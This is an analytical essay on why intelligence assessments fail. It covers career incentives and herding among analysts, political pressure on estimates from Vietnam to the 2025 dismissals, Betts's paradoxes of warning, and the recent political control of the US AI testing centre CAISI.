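Garicano and Posner draw on both models to analyse the failures over 11 September and Iraq, which seem to call for opposite reforms. Before the 2001 attacks, agencies did not share enough of what they knew, which is a reason to strengthen central direction. But analysts who see each other's conclusions early, and who depend on the same superiors for promotion, have more opportunity and more reason to herd. Centralisation may therefore help agencies assemble the evidence but leave fewer analysts who interpret it differently.

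Promotion can also affect which threats an assessor looks for. Garicano and Rayo give the example of an FBI field agent who, before the September 11 attacks, had to choose between pursuing leads in his own cases and working with others to find broader patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. The bureau had long concentrated on solving crimes, and an agent's contribution to a case is much easier to measure than a contribution to a warning. An agent who followed these incentives could miss a threat even if he reported honestly.

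The best statistical evidence about forecasts and careers comes from stock analysts. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 and compared their earnings forecasts with their later job moves. It ranked each analyst's accuracy against that of others covering the same companies, and counted a forecast as optimistic if it was above the consensus. The most accurate tenth of analysts were about 52 per cent more likely than others to move up to one of the ten most prestigious houses, and the least accurate tenth were about 62 per cent more likely to move down from one.

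Optimism also helped analysts' careers, even after Hong and Kubik controlled for accuracy. The most optimistic tenth were 90 per cent more likely to move to a higher-status brokerage and 38 per cent less likely to move to a lower-status one. Fewer than 3 per cent of experienced analysts at lower-status brokerages moved up in a typical year, so the 90 per cent increase amounts to about two and a half percentage points. The most pessimistic tenth did about as well as everyone else, so employers seem to have rewarded strong optimism more than they punished pessimism, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest penalty for pessimists.

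Hong and Kubik think brokerage houses valued optimists because favourable forecasts help to sell shares and win investment-banking business. They support this with the finding that inaccuracy hurt analysts' careers less, and optimism helped more, when the analysts covered companies that their own house had brought to the stock market. But they could not observe pay, and optimists may have had other qualities that employers liked, such as sales skill.

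*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than their seniors to lose their jobs for bold forecasts (those far from the consensus), even when they were no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as the herding model predicts. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) likewise found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts with more experience and a better record. Career fears among less experienced analysts would explain this, but so would differences in ability, since analysts who know more have better grounds for disagreeing with the consensus.

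These results apply only partly to government. Brokerage houses made money from optimism, whereas an intelligence agency may gain from either alarm or reassurance. Stock analysts also get a public score every few months and can move to a rival, while government analysts have fixed pay scales and some protection against dismissal. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) argues that employers adopt such bureaucratic rules partly because they cannot trust supervisors to reward people fairly. The rules weaken but do not remove the incentive to please a boss, since supervisors still control promotions and interesting assignments. Agency heads have the least protection because a president can usually dismiss them at will.

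Nobody appears to have matched intelligence analysts' forecasts with their promotions, as Hong and Kubik did for stock analysts. The Wall Street evidence makes it plausible that career incentives bias official assessments, but it cannot show how much or in which direction.

### What agencies stand to gain

An armed service that wants new weapons has a stake in what its analysts say about the enemy. Around 1960, American agencies disagreed about how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had ready. The US Air Force, which would get much of the money for American missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave much lower ones. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the Soviet Union, a joint estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Air Force intelligence dissented in favour of a higher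 figure, but the Soviet Union had only a handful.

Budgets explain this dispute better than a general military tendency toward alarm, since officers in all three services had military training. But an Air Force analyst may not have been thinking about money. People who spend their careers preparing for a missile war may sincerely find the signs of one more convincing than others do.

Civilian agencies often gave lower estimates of the Soviet arsenal. They had less to gain from a large one because they did not buy the weapons to counter it, and the State Department had some interest in keeping diplomacy possible. In a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts points out exceptions to this pattern of military and civilian bias. Lower estimates were also not always more accurate. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that American estimates had repeatedly understated how many missiles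 the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s. Civilian agencies also have an interest in raising alarm when they will receive money to deal with a threat, as many did with terrorism after 2001.

A military organisation's interest changes when it is assessing its own war. Before a war, a frightening enemy helps it obtain money. Once it is fighting, a report that the enemy is growing stronger suggests that the organisation is failing. Garicano and Rayo analyse a similar problem, in which a subordinate advises a boss on whether to continue a project. If the subordinate has a strong enough stake in continuing, he will recommend stopping only when failure is certain, so he gives the same recommendation when the news is moderately bad as when it is good. The boss may understand this and still follow the advice, because continuing is the better bet whenever the news is not terrible.

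Military intelligence officers can have a career incentive to support their service's view, because they may spend a few years in intelligence and then depend on the service for their next promotion. According to Betts's notes, promotion standards in the armed forces used to penalise intelligence officers, which encouraged capable people to avoid the work. The individual services had corrected this by the early 1970s, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the whole Pentagon, had not.

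### How a leader's wishes reach the page

A leader can influence an assessment by ordering a conclusion, choosing which questions to ask, appointing people who already hold the desired view, or doing nothing while analysts censor themselves. These methods differ most in the evidence they leave for an inquiry. An order may be recorded in a cable or remembered by somebody, while self-censorship leaves almost no trace.

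Leaders' questions can distort an assessment even if every answer is honest. An official who repeatedly asks whether a hostile state could be helping terrorists, and never asks how likely this is, will receive a lot of material on the possibility. Leaders can also choose which answers to pass on. The CIA criticised the results of American bombing in Indochina from 1964 onward but occasionally wrote a more hopeful paper. Betts notes that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, drew President Johnson's attention to one of these in June 1965.

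Leaders sometimes prefer not to ask their staff for an assessment. Garicano and Rayo model a boss who faces a heavy penalty for continuing a project after receiving bad news, but not for continuing in ignorance. Suppose a policy is worth 100 to a leader if it succeeds, nothing if it fails and 10 if the leader abandons it. The staff would report good news half the time (a 90 per cent chance of success), bad news three times in ten (a 30 per cent chance) and terrible news two times in ten (no chance). A leader who carries on without asking can expect 54. Without the penalty, a leader who asked would stop only after terrible news and could expect 56. With the penalty, a leader who asked would also stop after bad news and could expect only 50, so it is better not to ask. Garicano and Rayo cite the real case of the White House counsel who told President George W. Bush in 2002 that, for his own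 protection, he did not need the details of how the government was interrogating prisoners.

Appointments shape assessments more slowly, but they make orders unnecessary. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside experts, called Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet aims. Its members were known for thinking that the CIA underrated the Soviet threat, and they concluded that it did. They may have been sincere, but whoever chose them could predict roughly what they would write.

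McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, argues that nobody can build a truly neutral hierarchy of analysts or separate their evaluation of the evidence from the decision it will serve, so conclusions are driven from the top down. Analysts plainly do resist, so this claim goes too far if it means they never do. But resistance on one question does not prove independence on another. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* argues that officials choose which disputes to pursue, so analysts who resisted pressure over Iraq's terrorist links may still have yielded to it over weapons.

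### Why leaders want alarm in one case and reassurance in another

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, asks in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) why leaders sometimes press intelligence agencies for support and sometimes ignore them. He finds that leaders apply pressure when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and face strong domestic opposition to it. The public assumes that secret agencies know more than anyone else, so intelligence is useful in such a dispute and open disagreement from the agencies is dangerous. A leader who has made no public commitment, or whose critics are weak, can ignore an unwelcome estimate.

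In June 1964, under President Johnson, the CIA's estimators doubted the domino theory, the belief that if South Vietnam became communist, its neighbours would quickly follow. Their view undermined a main argument for defending South Vietnam, but the administration took little notice and did not make them change it. By 1967 nearly half a million American troops were in Vietnam, opposition at home was growing, and Johnson was telling the public that the war was going well. That year officials put considerable pressure on the CIA over its estimate of enemy strength. Comparing one president's behaviour at two stages of the same war is a better test of what leads to such pressure than comparing different presidents, although much else had changed between 1964 and 1967.

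On this account, leaders want to hear whatever supports their current policy. In 1967 Johnson needed the enemy in Vietnam to appear to be weakening. Two years later President Nixon needed the Soviet Union to appear threatening, because he wanted Congress to pay for Safeguard, a system for shooting down missiles. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, said publicly that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. A draft intelligence estimate called this unlikely. After Laird's office objected, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, removed the passage, and the State Department's intelligence bureau restored its substance as a dissenting footnote. Helms had also approved the 1967 compromise on Vietnam, so he had yielded to pressure for a more reassuring assessment as well as for a more alarming one.

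### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the US military command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, put communist strength in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, had studied captured documents and thought the true figure might be twice that. Westmoreland was trying to kill or capture enemy soldiers faster than the communists could replace them, and a much higher count would have suggested that he was far from succeeding.

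Most of the disagreement concerned the village militias, which the CIA thought had more than 100,000 members. The military argued, reasonably, that these were largely old people, women and boys with few weapons, and that they did not belong in a count of fighting forces. But militia members laid mines and booby traps that killed American soldiers. Adams also objected that the military included dead militia members in its count of enemy losses, so leaving living ones out of the enemy's strength would make the enemy seem to be shrinking faster than it was.

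Some evidence of political motive comes from the officials' own messages. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington to oppose a total above 400,000, arguing that the press would draw a gloomy conclusion from it. In September George Carver, who handled Vietnam for Helms, went to Saigon to negotiate. He reported that the military's representatives were stonewalling and that Westmoreland had given an instruction "tantamount to direct order" that the total must not exceed 300,000.

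Carver soon reached a compromise, which Helms accepted. The November 1967 estimate put the enemy's military forces at 223,000 to 248,000, counted political organisers separately and described the militias without giving a number. A reader who looked only at the total would have thought the enemy smaller than the US military itself had been saying.

The dispute combined several kinds of pressure. Carver's cable suggests a direct order inside the military command. Nobody seems to have ordered the CIA to accept the lower figure, and Helms probably preferred an agreed estimate to a public quarrel with the army. That was self-censorship, though he might have called it ordinary bargaining. No known document shows Johnson demanding a particular number, and he had little need to, since everyone involved knew what he was telling the public.

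At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. The attacks made the lower figure look wrong, but they do not settle who was right. Regular units and guerrillas, rather than village militias, did most of the fighting, and Adams had extrapolated from documents that covered only some areas. A stronger criticism of the estimate is that officials argued about how the press would react instead of about the evidence.

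Adams kept his job despite making formal complaints about the affair. He left the CIA in 1973 and published his account in Harper's two years later as "Vietnam Cover-Up: Playing War With Numbers". In 1982 the television network CBS accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to hide the enemy's strength. Westmoreland sued for libel but dropped the case in 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury.

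### The dismissals of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law, to deport suspected members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The act applies to an invasion by a foreign nation or government, and Trump said in his proclamation that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, reported that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, saying some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

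The memorandum became public in early May. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Officials accused the two of political bias but did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check the charge.

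Timing is not the only evidence of retaliation. The New York Times reported that before the council finished the memorandum, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked for it to be rewritten so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. A superior may properly ask for better analysis, but protecting a politician from embarrassment is not an analytical reason. The council kept its main conclusion, and its leaders then lost their posts. Retaliation is therefore a plausible explanation, but it is unproven. Collins held his post only in an acting capacity, the officials' accusations may have had some undisclosed basis, and nobody has published a document giving the memorandum as the reason.

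The case of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the DIA, is harder to interpret. On 22 June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. A preliminary, low-confidence DIA assessment suggested that they had set the nuclear programme back only a few months. It leaked within two days. The White House called it wrong, and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said newer intelligence indicated severe damage that would take years to repair.

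Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Kruse two months later. Officials cited a loss of confidence and gave no details. Hegseth may have been punishing him for the assessment, for the leak, or for something unconnected with Iran. On the same day he removed the head of the Navy Reserve and the admiral who led naval special warfare, neither of whom was responsible for the assessment. The administration had dismissed many other senior officers that year, so Kruse might have lost his post anyway. Outsiders who want to know why an official was removed, whether at the DIA or at CAISI, often have little more than the date and the government's statement.

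The Iran episode also shows how quickly a leader's needs can change. In March Gabbard told Congress that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. In June, when Trump was considering an attack, he said she was wrong. To support his policy, Trump needed an alarming assessment of Iran's programme before the strikes and a reassuring one afterwards. Gabbard kept her post that summer despite her unwelcome assessment, though she also said publicly that the press had taken her testimony out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months.

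A dismissal can influence other analysts whatever its true cause. If DIA staff believe Kruse lost his job over the Iran assessment, they have a reason to soften the next one, even if that was not why Hegseth dismissed him. The government could weaken that belief by giving a specific reason for the dismissal, but it has not. Whether analysts have softened their reports since 2025 is unknown and will be difficult to find out while the reports remain secret.

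## Betts's paradoxes of warning

If leaders stopped punishing unwelcome assessments, analysts would probably write more honestly, but some attacks would still be a surprise. Richard Betts, an American political scientist who also worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee and the National Security Council, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He saw many of their causes as dilemmas, in which easing one problem makes another worse.

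### Why leaders are surprised despite warnings

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts named three obstacles to certainty: ambiguous evidence, ambivalent judgment and the decay of reforms. Troops near a border may be there to attack, bluff, train or defend, and they often look much the same in each case. Copple describes a meeting at which American military planners tried to define "unambiguous warning" and were still arguing after ninety minutes. An honest analyst with good evidence for two opposite conclusions will sound undecided, which leaves leaders free to believe the one they prefer.

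Betts, writing about how reforms decay, quotes the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who thought that most organisations eventually put their authority, rivalries and doctrines ahead of knowledge. The post of national intelligence officer for warning may be an example. The US government created it in 1978 and kept it until 2011, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025).

Betts blamed leaders more than analysts, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. In 1980 he complained that scholars were preoccupied with collecting better intelligence, when the harder problem was getting governments to respond to the warnings they already had. Betts (1982) went further in *Surprise Attack*, arguing that surprise attacks occur because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June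 1941, but thought he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Hitler.

Betts's thesis explains Stalin's mistake better than it explains some others. In 1973 Israel's intelligence chief was more reassuring than the generals he advised, and in 1990 CIA analysts themselves thought Iraq was unlikely to start a war. The thesis also depends on what counts as a warning, because almost every victim had an accurate report somewhere in its files, but far fewer had an explicit message that an attack was coming.

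If Betts is even partly right, punishing assessors after a surprise will often punish the wrong people. *Surprise Attack and Strategic Warning*, an undated set of teaching notes on his work, repeats a Washington joke that there are only policy successes and intelligence failures.

### Warnings that prevent the attack

A warning that deters an attack looks like a false alarm, as in the border example. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who wrote in 1976 that the intelligence service's success would then be the "falsification of its predictions".

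The same effect distorts what scholars can learn from history. Suppose enemies plan twenty surprise attacks and the victims get good warning of ten. Eight of those ten are called off, so twelve attacks go ahead, only two of them after a good warning. A historian who studies the twelve will find that warning failed in ten, or 83 per cent, although it failed in only half of the twenty planned attacks. The eight good warnings of attacks that were called off will look like false alarms.

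Agencies can also abuse this argument, since it lets them claim that any false alarm was an attack they deterred. Checking the claim requires evidence of what the enemy intended and why it changed its mind, which usually comes years later, if at all. Israel had mobilised when Egypt postponed its attack in May 1973, but even this case is unclear because historians give other reasons for the postponement.

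### More sensitive warning

Another of Betts's paradoxes follows from warning fatigue. Making a warning system more sensitive reduces the risk of surprise, but the extra false alarms make people less sensitive to the next warning, so the country may end up no better protected.

The warning fatigue Betts describes is a real risk of frequent alarms, but it need not cancel the benefit of catching more threats. The outcome depends on how strongly leaders react. In the earlier border example, analysts who lowered their criterion from 2 to 0 caught 84 of 100 real dangers instead of 16. If leaders had acted on every warning before the change, the country would respond to fewer real dangers afterwards only if they ignored more than four in five warnings. The evidence on warning fatigue is too mixed to assume so strong a reaction.

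### Experts and exceptional cases

Betts repeats a story about a researcher in the British Foreign Office who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war, and each time he denied them. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. He was right in 46 of 48 years, or about 96 per cent of the time. The story may well be invented, but it shows how a forecaster can be very accurate and still useless for warning. He gave the same answer in 1914 and 1939 as in every other year, so nobody could use it to decide when to prepare.

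Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli Military Intelligence in 1973, told a similar story, which Azar Gat of Tel Aviv University retells in INSS's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024). A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue parrot predicts peace every day. Zeira asked which parrot you would believe after thousands of peaceful days. Neither parrot looks at the evidence, so both have a d-prime of zero.

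Betts (1983), in *Warning Dilemmas*, took up the harder problem of experts who do look at the evidence. He contrasted "normal theory", an expert's understanding of how a government usually behaves, with "exceptional theory", which explains why it might behave differently this time. In September 1962 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place missiles in Cuba that could strike the United States, because this would break with Soviet practice as they knew it. John McCone, the director of the CIA, was a businessman rather than a Soviet specialist. He suspected that the missiles were coming, and aerial photographs proved him right in October.

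Betts wrote in 2007 that experts usually predict better but "in unusual situations the nonexpert may do better", as quoted in a review by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). This does not mean that presidents should prefer businessmen to specialists. Suppose the usual pattern holds in nineteen cases out of twenty, and that the expert always expects it to hold while a dissenter always expects an exception. A leader who always sides with the expert is wrong once, and one who always sides with the dissenter is wrong nineteen times. A leader would do best to side with the dissenter only in the exceptional case, but one who could recognise that case in advance would not need either adviser.

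The dilemma is less severe if leaders don't have to choose between the expert's forecast and a dissenting argument. A good dissent might raise the estimated chance of a surprise from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The expert would still be more likely to be right, but the extra risk could easily justify a cheap precaution, such as another reconnaissance flight.

### Problems with the proposed cures

Betts concluded in 1978 that the usual remedies are either impractical, because leaders have too little time, or mixed blessings that create new problems while solving old ones. This is milder than the teaching notes' description of reorganisations as "fruitless", since a mixed blessing may still be worth having.

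In worst-case analysis, analysts assume that an enemy will do the most harmful thing it can, so they no longer have to guess its intentions. But most armed neighbours could do serious harm on any day. A government that prepared for all of it would spend enormous sums, and might frighten a neighbour into attacking. And if analysts describe the worst case in every estimate, a leader can't tell which threats deserve attention this month, and will probably start to discount them all.

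The political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which officials with different views argue their cases before the leader. George thought it would work only if no side had a great advantage in power, competence, information or bargaining skill. Betts replied that nobody can equalise most of these by design. If somebody did, wrong arguments would gain strength along with right ones, and a leader who is not an expert would struggle to judge between experts who disagree. Betts also saw time as a problem, recalling that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never managed to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his own work.

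A devil's advocate is assigned to attack the majority view. The role protects dissent because nobody can punish the advocate for disloyalty, but colleagues who know that the advocate has to disagree have a reason not to listen. An advocate who objects to every reassuring estimate comes to resemble the red parrot. The exercise can also do harm if politely hearing the other side makes leaders more confident in the majority view. A sincere dissenter would be more convincing, but whoever picks the dissenter can influence the result, as with Team B in 1976. Israeli Military Intelligence set up a permanent devil's advocate unit after the 1973 war, but it did not prevent the surprise of October 2023.

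Consolidation helps agencies assemble the evidence but, as Garicano and Posner's analysis suggested, leaves fewer people to interpret it differently. In 2005 a presidential commission recommended more centres to combine analysis from different agencies. According to a CIA review of his 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts warned that such centres would reduce competition among analysts, become large bureaucracies and create new barriers to sharing information. Sharing information more widely can also expose more secrets to a spy. Reformers wanted fewer people to have access to secrets after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Russian spy, but about a decade later, after the attacks of 2001, they wanted agencies to share more.

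The remedy for one warning failure can cause another. A Senate committee criticised officials for relying on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis, which contributed to the failure to foresee the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In 1973, officials had made the opposite mistake over Egypt and Syria, disregarding alarming reports because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished work.

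The war of 1973 also provides a rough test of reorganisation. Betts lists six changes that Shlaim discussed for Israel after the war, including an intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central evaluation unit. Washington already had a counterpart to each, yet American intelligence also failed to foresee the war. In *Strategic Surprise*, a reply to Gat, Barnea (2025) nevertheless thinks Israel has suffered from resisting reform. Israel did appoint an adviser to the prime minister, Yehoshafat Harkabi, but he resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and that the agencies would not cooperate. Barnea wants Israel to study American and British reforms. Such reforms have not prevented every surprise for the United States, though it might have suffered more without them.

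Betts also counted sanctions and incentives for analysts among the cures that were mixed blessings. An employer who paid for correct forecasts would have rewarded the British official in 46 years out of 48. Heavier penalties for misses might only have started a round of accountability ping-pong, with analysts blamed first for misses and then for false alarms. Protecting analysts from all such pressure also has a drawback, because an analyst who keeps well away from politics may not know what leaders need to decide, or may not get their attention. Betts has a chapter on this trade-off in *Enemies of Intelligence*, entitled "Incorruptibility or Influence?"

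These objections show that the remedies have drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Showing that would require measuring both, which Betts did not do. He seems to accept that some changes are worth making, since in 2007 he favoured gradual reform over radical change.

### Whether failure is inevitable

The claim that failure is inevitable can mean that some failures will always occur or that nobody can make them less frequent. Only the first is well supported. If a country faces twenty surprise attacks over a century and its assessors have a 10 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss is 88 per cent. A reform that halved the chance of missing each attack would still leave a 64 per cent chance of at least one miss. Somebody would probably call the reform a failure, even though it cut the expected number of misses from two to one.

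Betts wrote in 2007 that "the awful truth is that the best of intelligence systems will have big failures." This is a modest claim, since it still allows some systems to be better than others. The judge Richard Posner argued similarly in the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that intelligence can be improved but cannot be fixed like a broken watch, because the causes of failure are part of its nature.

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work, which holds that accurate signals are always in the pipeline before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. The presence of these signals gives scholars a reason to keep looking for better methods, but, as Wohlstetter argued about Pearl Harbor, the signals are easy to pick out only afterwards.

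Gat provides the starkest evidence for pessimism. He lists thirteen surprise attacks at or near the start of wars, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He says these are all the attempts made in the twentieth century and that every one achieved surprise, however the victim had organised its intelligence. Surprise attacks later in a war have succeeded less consistently. Gat argues that early attacks succeed because armies cannot stay fully alert through long periods of peace, and because victims who see an enemy's preparations often find an innocent explanation for them.

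Thirteen cases are too few to show that warning never works. If good warning foiled one attempt in ten, all thirteen would still succeed about a quarter of the time. Gat's list also leaves out any attack that a government called off because its target was ready. He replies that historians know the century's wars too well to have missed failed attempts, and that even if attackers can wait for a good moment, it is astonishing that all those who went ahead succeeded. It is less astonishing if they went ahead only when the victim looked unprepared. The list is good evidence that a patient attacker can usually achieve surprise, but it cannot show how many wars readiness prevented.

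Warnings have also succeeded. Barnea reports that the Mossad warned Israel's leaders that the Shah of Iran would fall, a year before he did in 1979, which gave them time to stockpile oil, while the United States was taken by surprise. Gat himself treats the American warning about Ukraine in 2022 as an exception. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compares successes with failures, which is a better way to find out what helps. Midway is a well-known success. Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when Japan would strike next. Edwin Layton, the intelligence officer who had served under Kimmel, passed the forecast to the new commander, Chester Nimitz, who believed it and ambushed the Japanese fleet.

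These cases make it hard to argue that nobody can reduce the rate of failure. They do not show how far it could fall, or whether peacetime agencies could do as well as wartime codebreakers did.

Barnea's own method is to weigh the harm an attack would do as well as its likelihood. On the night before the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israeli officers thought an attack improbable. He argues that they should have asked what would happen if they were wrong, and should have ordered an alert at dawn. His method follows from the formula for the warning threshold but, like Handel's advice to mobilise whenever in doubt, it risks too many false alarms.

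### Partial success

In his answer to Barnea, Gat protested that he had never called surprise nearly inevitable. He argued that warning is not "all or nothing". In the weeks before the 1973 war, Israeli Military Intelligence wrongly judged that Syria would not attack, but it also reported how many Syrian troops were gathering. The army responded by raising the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177. During the false alarm that spring, it had also moved the base of a reserve armoured brigade closer to the front. Gat thinks these two steps saved the Golan, which would mean that a wrong assessment and a false alarm both contributed to Israel's defence.

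To describe such mixed results, Ikani proposes rating a warning on three scales rather than calling it a success or a failure: whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether leaders were willing to listen. She applies the scales to Britain before the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States before Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Ratings within a single case often differed, and doing well on one scale could make it harder to do well on another. The warnings to Ukraine in 2022 would score highly for analysis and delivery but poorly for the response of Ukraine's leaders.

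Betts had made part of this argument in 1980, when he objected to treating surprise as absolute rather than a matter of degree. Ikani's scales make it easier to see where a warning failed. She observes that people still divide warnings into successes and failures partly because doing so helps them assign praise and blame. Separate ratings might help them assign blame more fairly, to an analyst who misread the evidence or a minister who ignored a clear message. But hindsight would still affect judgments of what analysts should have understood, and an agency could excuse itself by pointing to its highest rating.

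If some surprises are unavoidable, governments also need to limit the damage from them. Gat wants Israel to keep enough troops on its borders to prevent a collapse even without warning. In 1982, Betts gave NATO similar advice about defending Western Europe, urging it to make sure it could bring its existing forces to bear when needed. Like Handel's plan for fighting without warning, these measures would allow a higher warning threshold. But they are expensive, and leaders who have not yet been surprised may be no more willing to pay for them than to act on a warning.

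## Political control of the US and UK government AI testers

Neither CAISI nor AISI can make anyone act on its findings, so their work matters only if people with power choose to act on it. Since 2025 the US government has changed CAISI's mission, its directors, the officials it reports to and how much of its work is public. These changes have affected what staff stand to gain or lose by warning of a danger, though nobody has shown that they altered a particular finding.

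### A new mission

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become CAISI. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive reported that Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He also said the department would look for threats in both American and foreign systems, so the change did not end threat assessment.

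CAISI has been given duties that conflict with threat assessment. According to the mission statement on NIST's website, it is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government and should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. A frightening report about an American model could give a foreign regulator a reason to impose such rules, so CAISI has an incentive to reassure people about American products.

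Under its mission statement, CAISI is also supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as help with hacking or chemical weapons. This focus is close to the opposite of what the Rumsfeld Commission wanted from missile analysts in 1998. It has some merit, because showing that a model can write a working attack is harder to dismiss than an opinion. But nobody can demonstrate in advance that future systems will escape human control, which is roughly the danger AISI's staff raised with the British prime minister in November 2026. The emphasis on demonstration raises the threshold for warning most for dangers that are new or still some way off, where strategic warning would be most useful.

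The second renaming, in autumn 2026, probably means less than the first. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that President Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". CAISI's new name uses his preferred term, "super intelligence".

### The departures of Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. He had been a researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defence Secretary Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk.

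The Commerce Department's version is milder. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The accounts differ over who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job.

On either account, Burns had no time to deliver an assessment, so this was not punishment for a finding. It was closer to Team B in 1976, where the influence came from choosing the members. Most people who know how to test the strongest AI models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. If candidates conclude that they could lose the post because of a former employer, fewer good ones will apply, and CAISI may become worse at telling real dangers from harmless results. The staff who remained may also have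 concluded that it was risky to seem friendly to Anthropic, which could make them harsher about its models or more reluctant to repeat a warning it had given.

Chris Fall, who had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, had simply called him the next director. *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, by Johnson, reports that the department gave no details of the circumstances. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had reportedly ousted both Burns and Fall, but the reporting on Fall describes only a resignation.

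NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Such rapid turnover discourages warnings about slow dangers. If a director expects to stay three months, a missed danger that takes a year to emerge will be a successor's problem, while an unwelcome warning will annoy superiors immediately. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has little time to defend a tester whose report has caused trouble.

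### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, between the two departures, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention CAISI. It requires consultation with the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, about the general design, but does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST about the threshold.

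Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. In August the White House said it would not publish its framework for vetting new models, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. Only the companies invited to take part would know the details. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

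A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, the instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The White House said publicly only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

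Security and confidentiality are better reasons for leaving out technical details, or for publishing late, than for withholding every conclusion. A report may help attackers if it identifies the model best at turning a software flaw into an attack, or describes a safeguard that fails. Developers also lend CAISI unreleased models in confidence.

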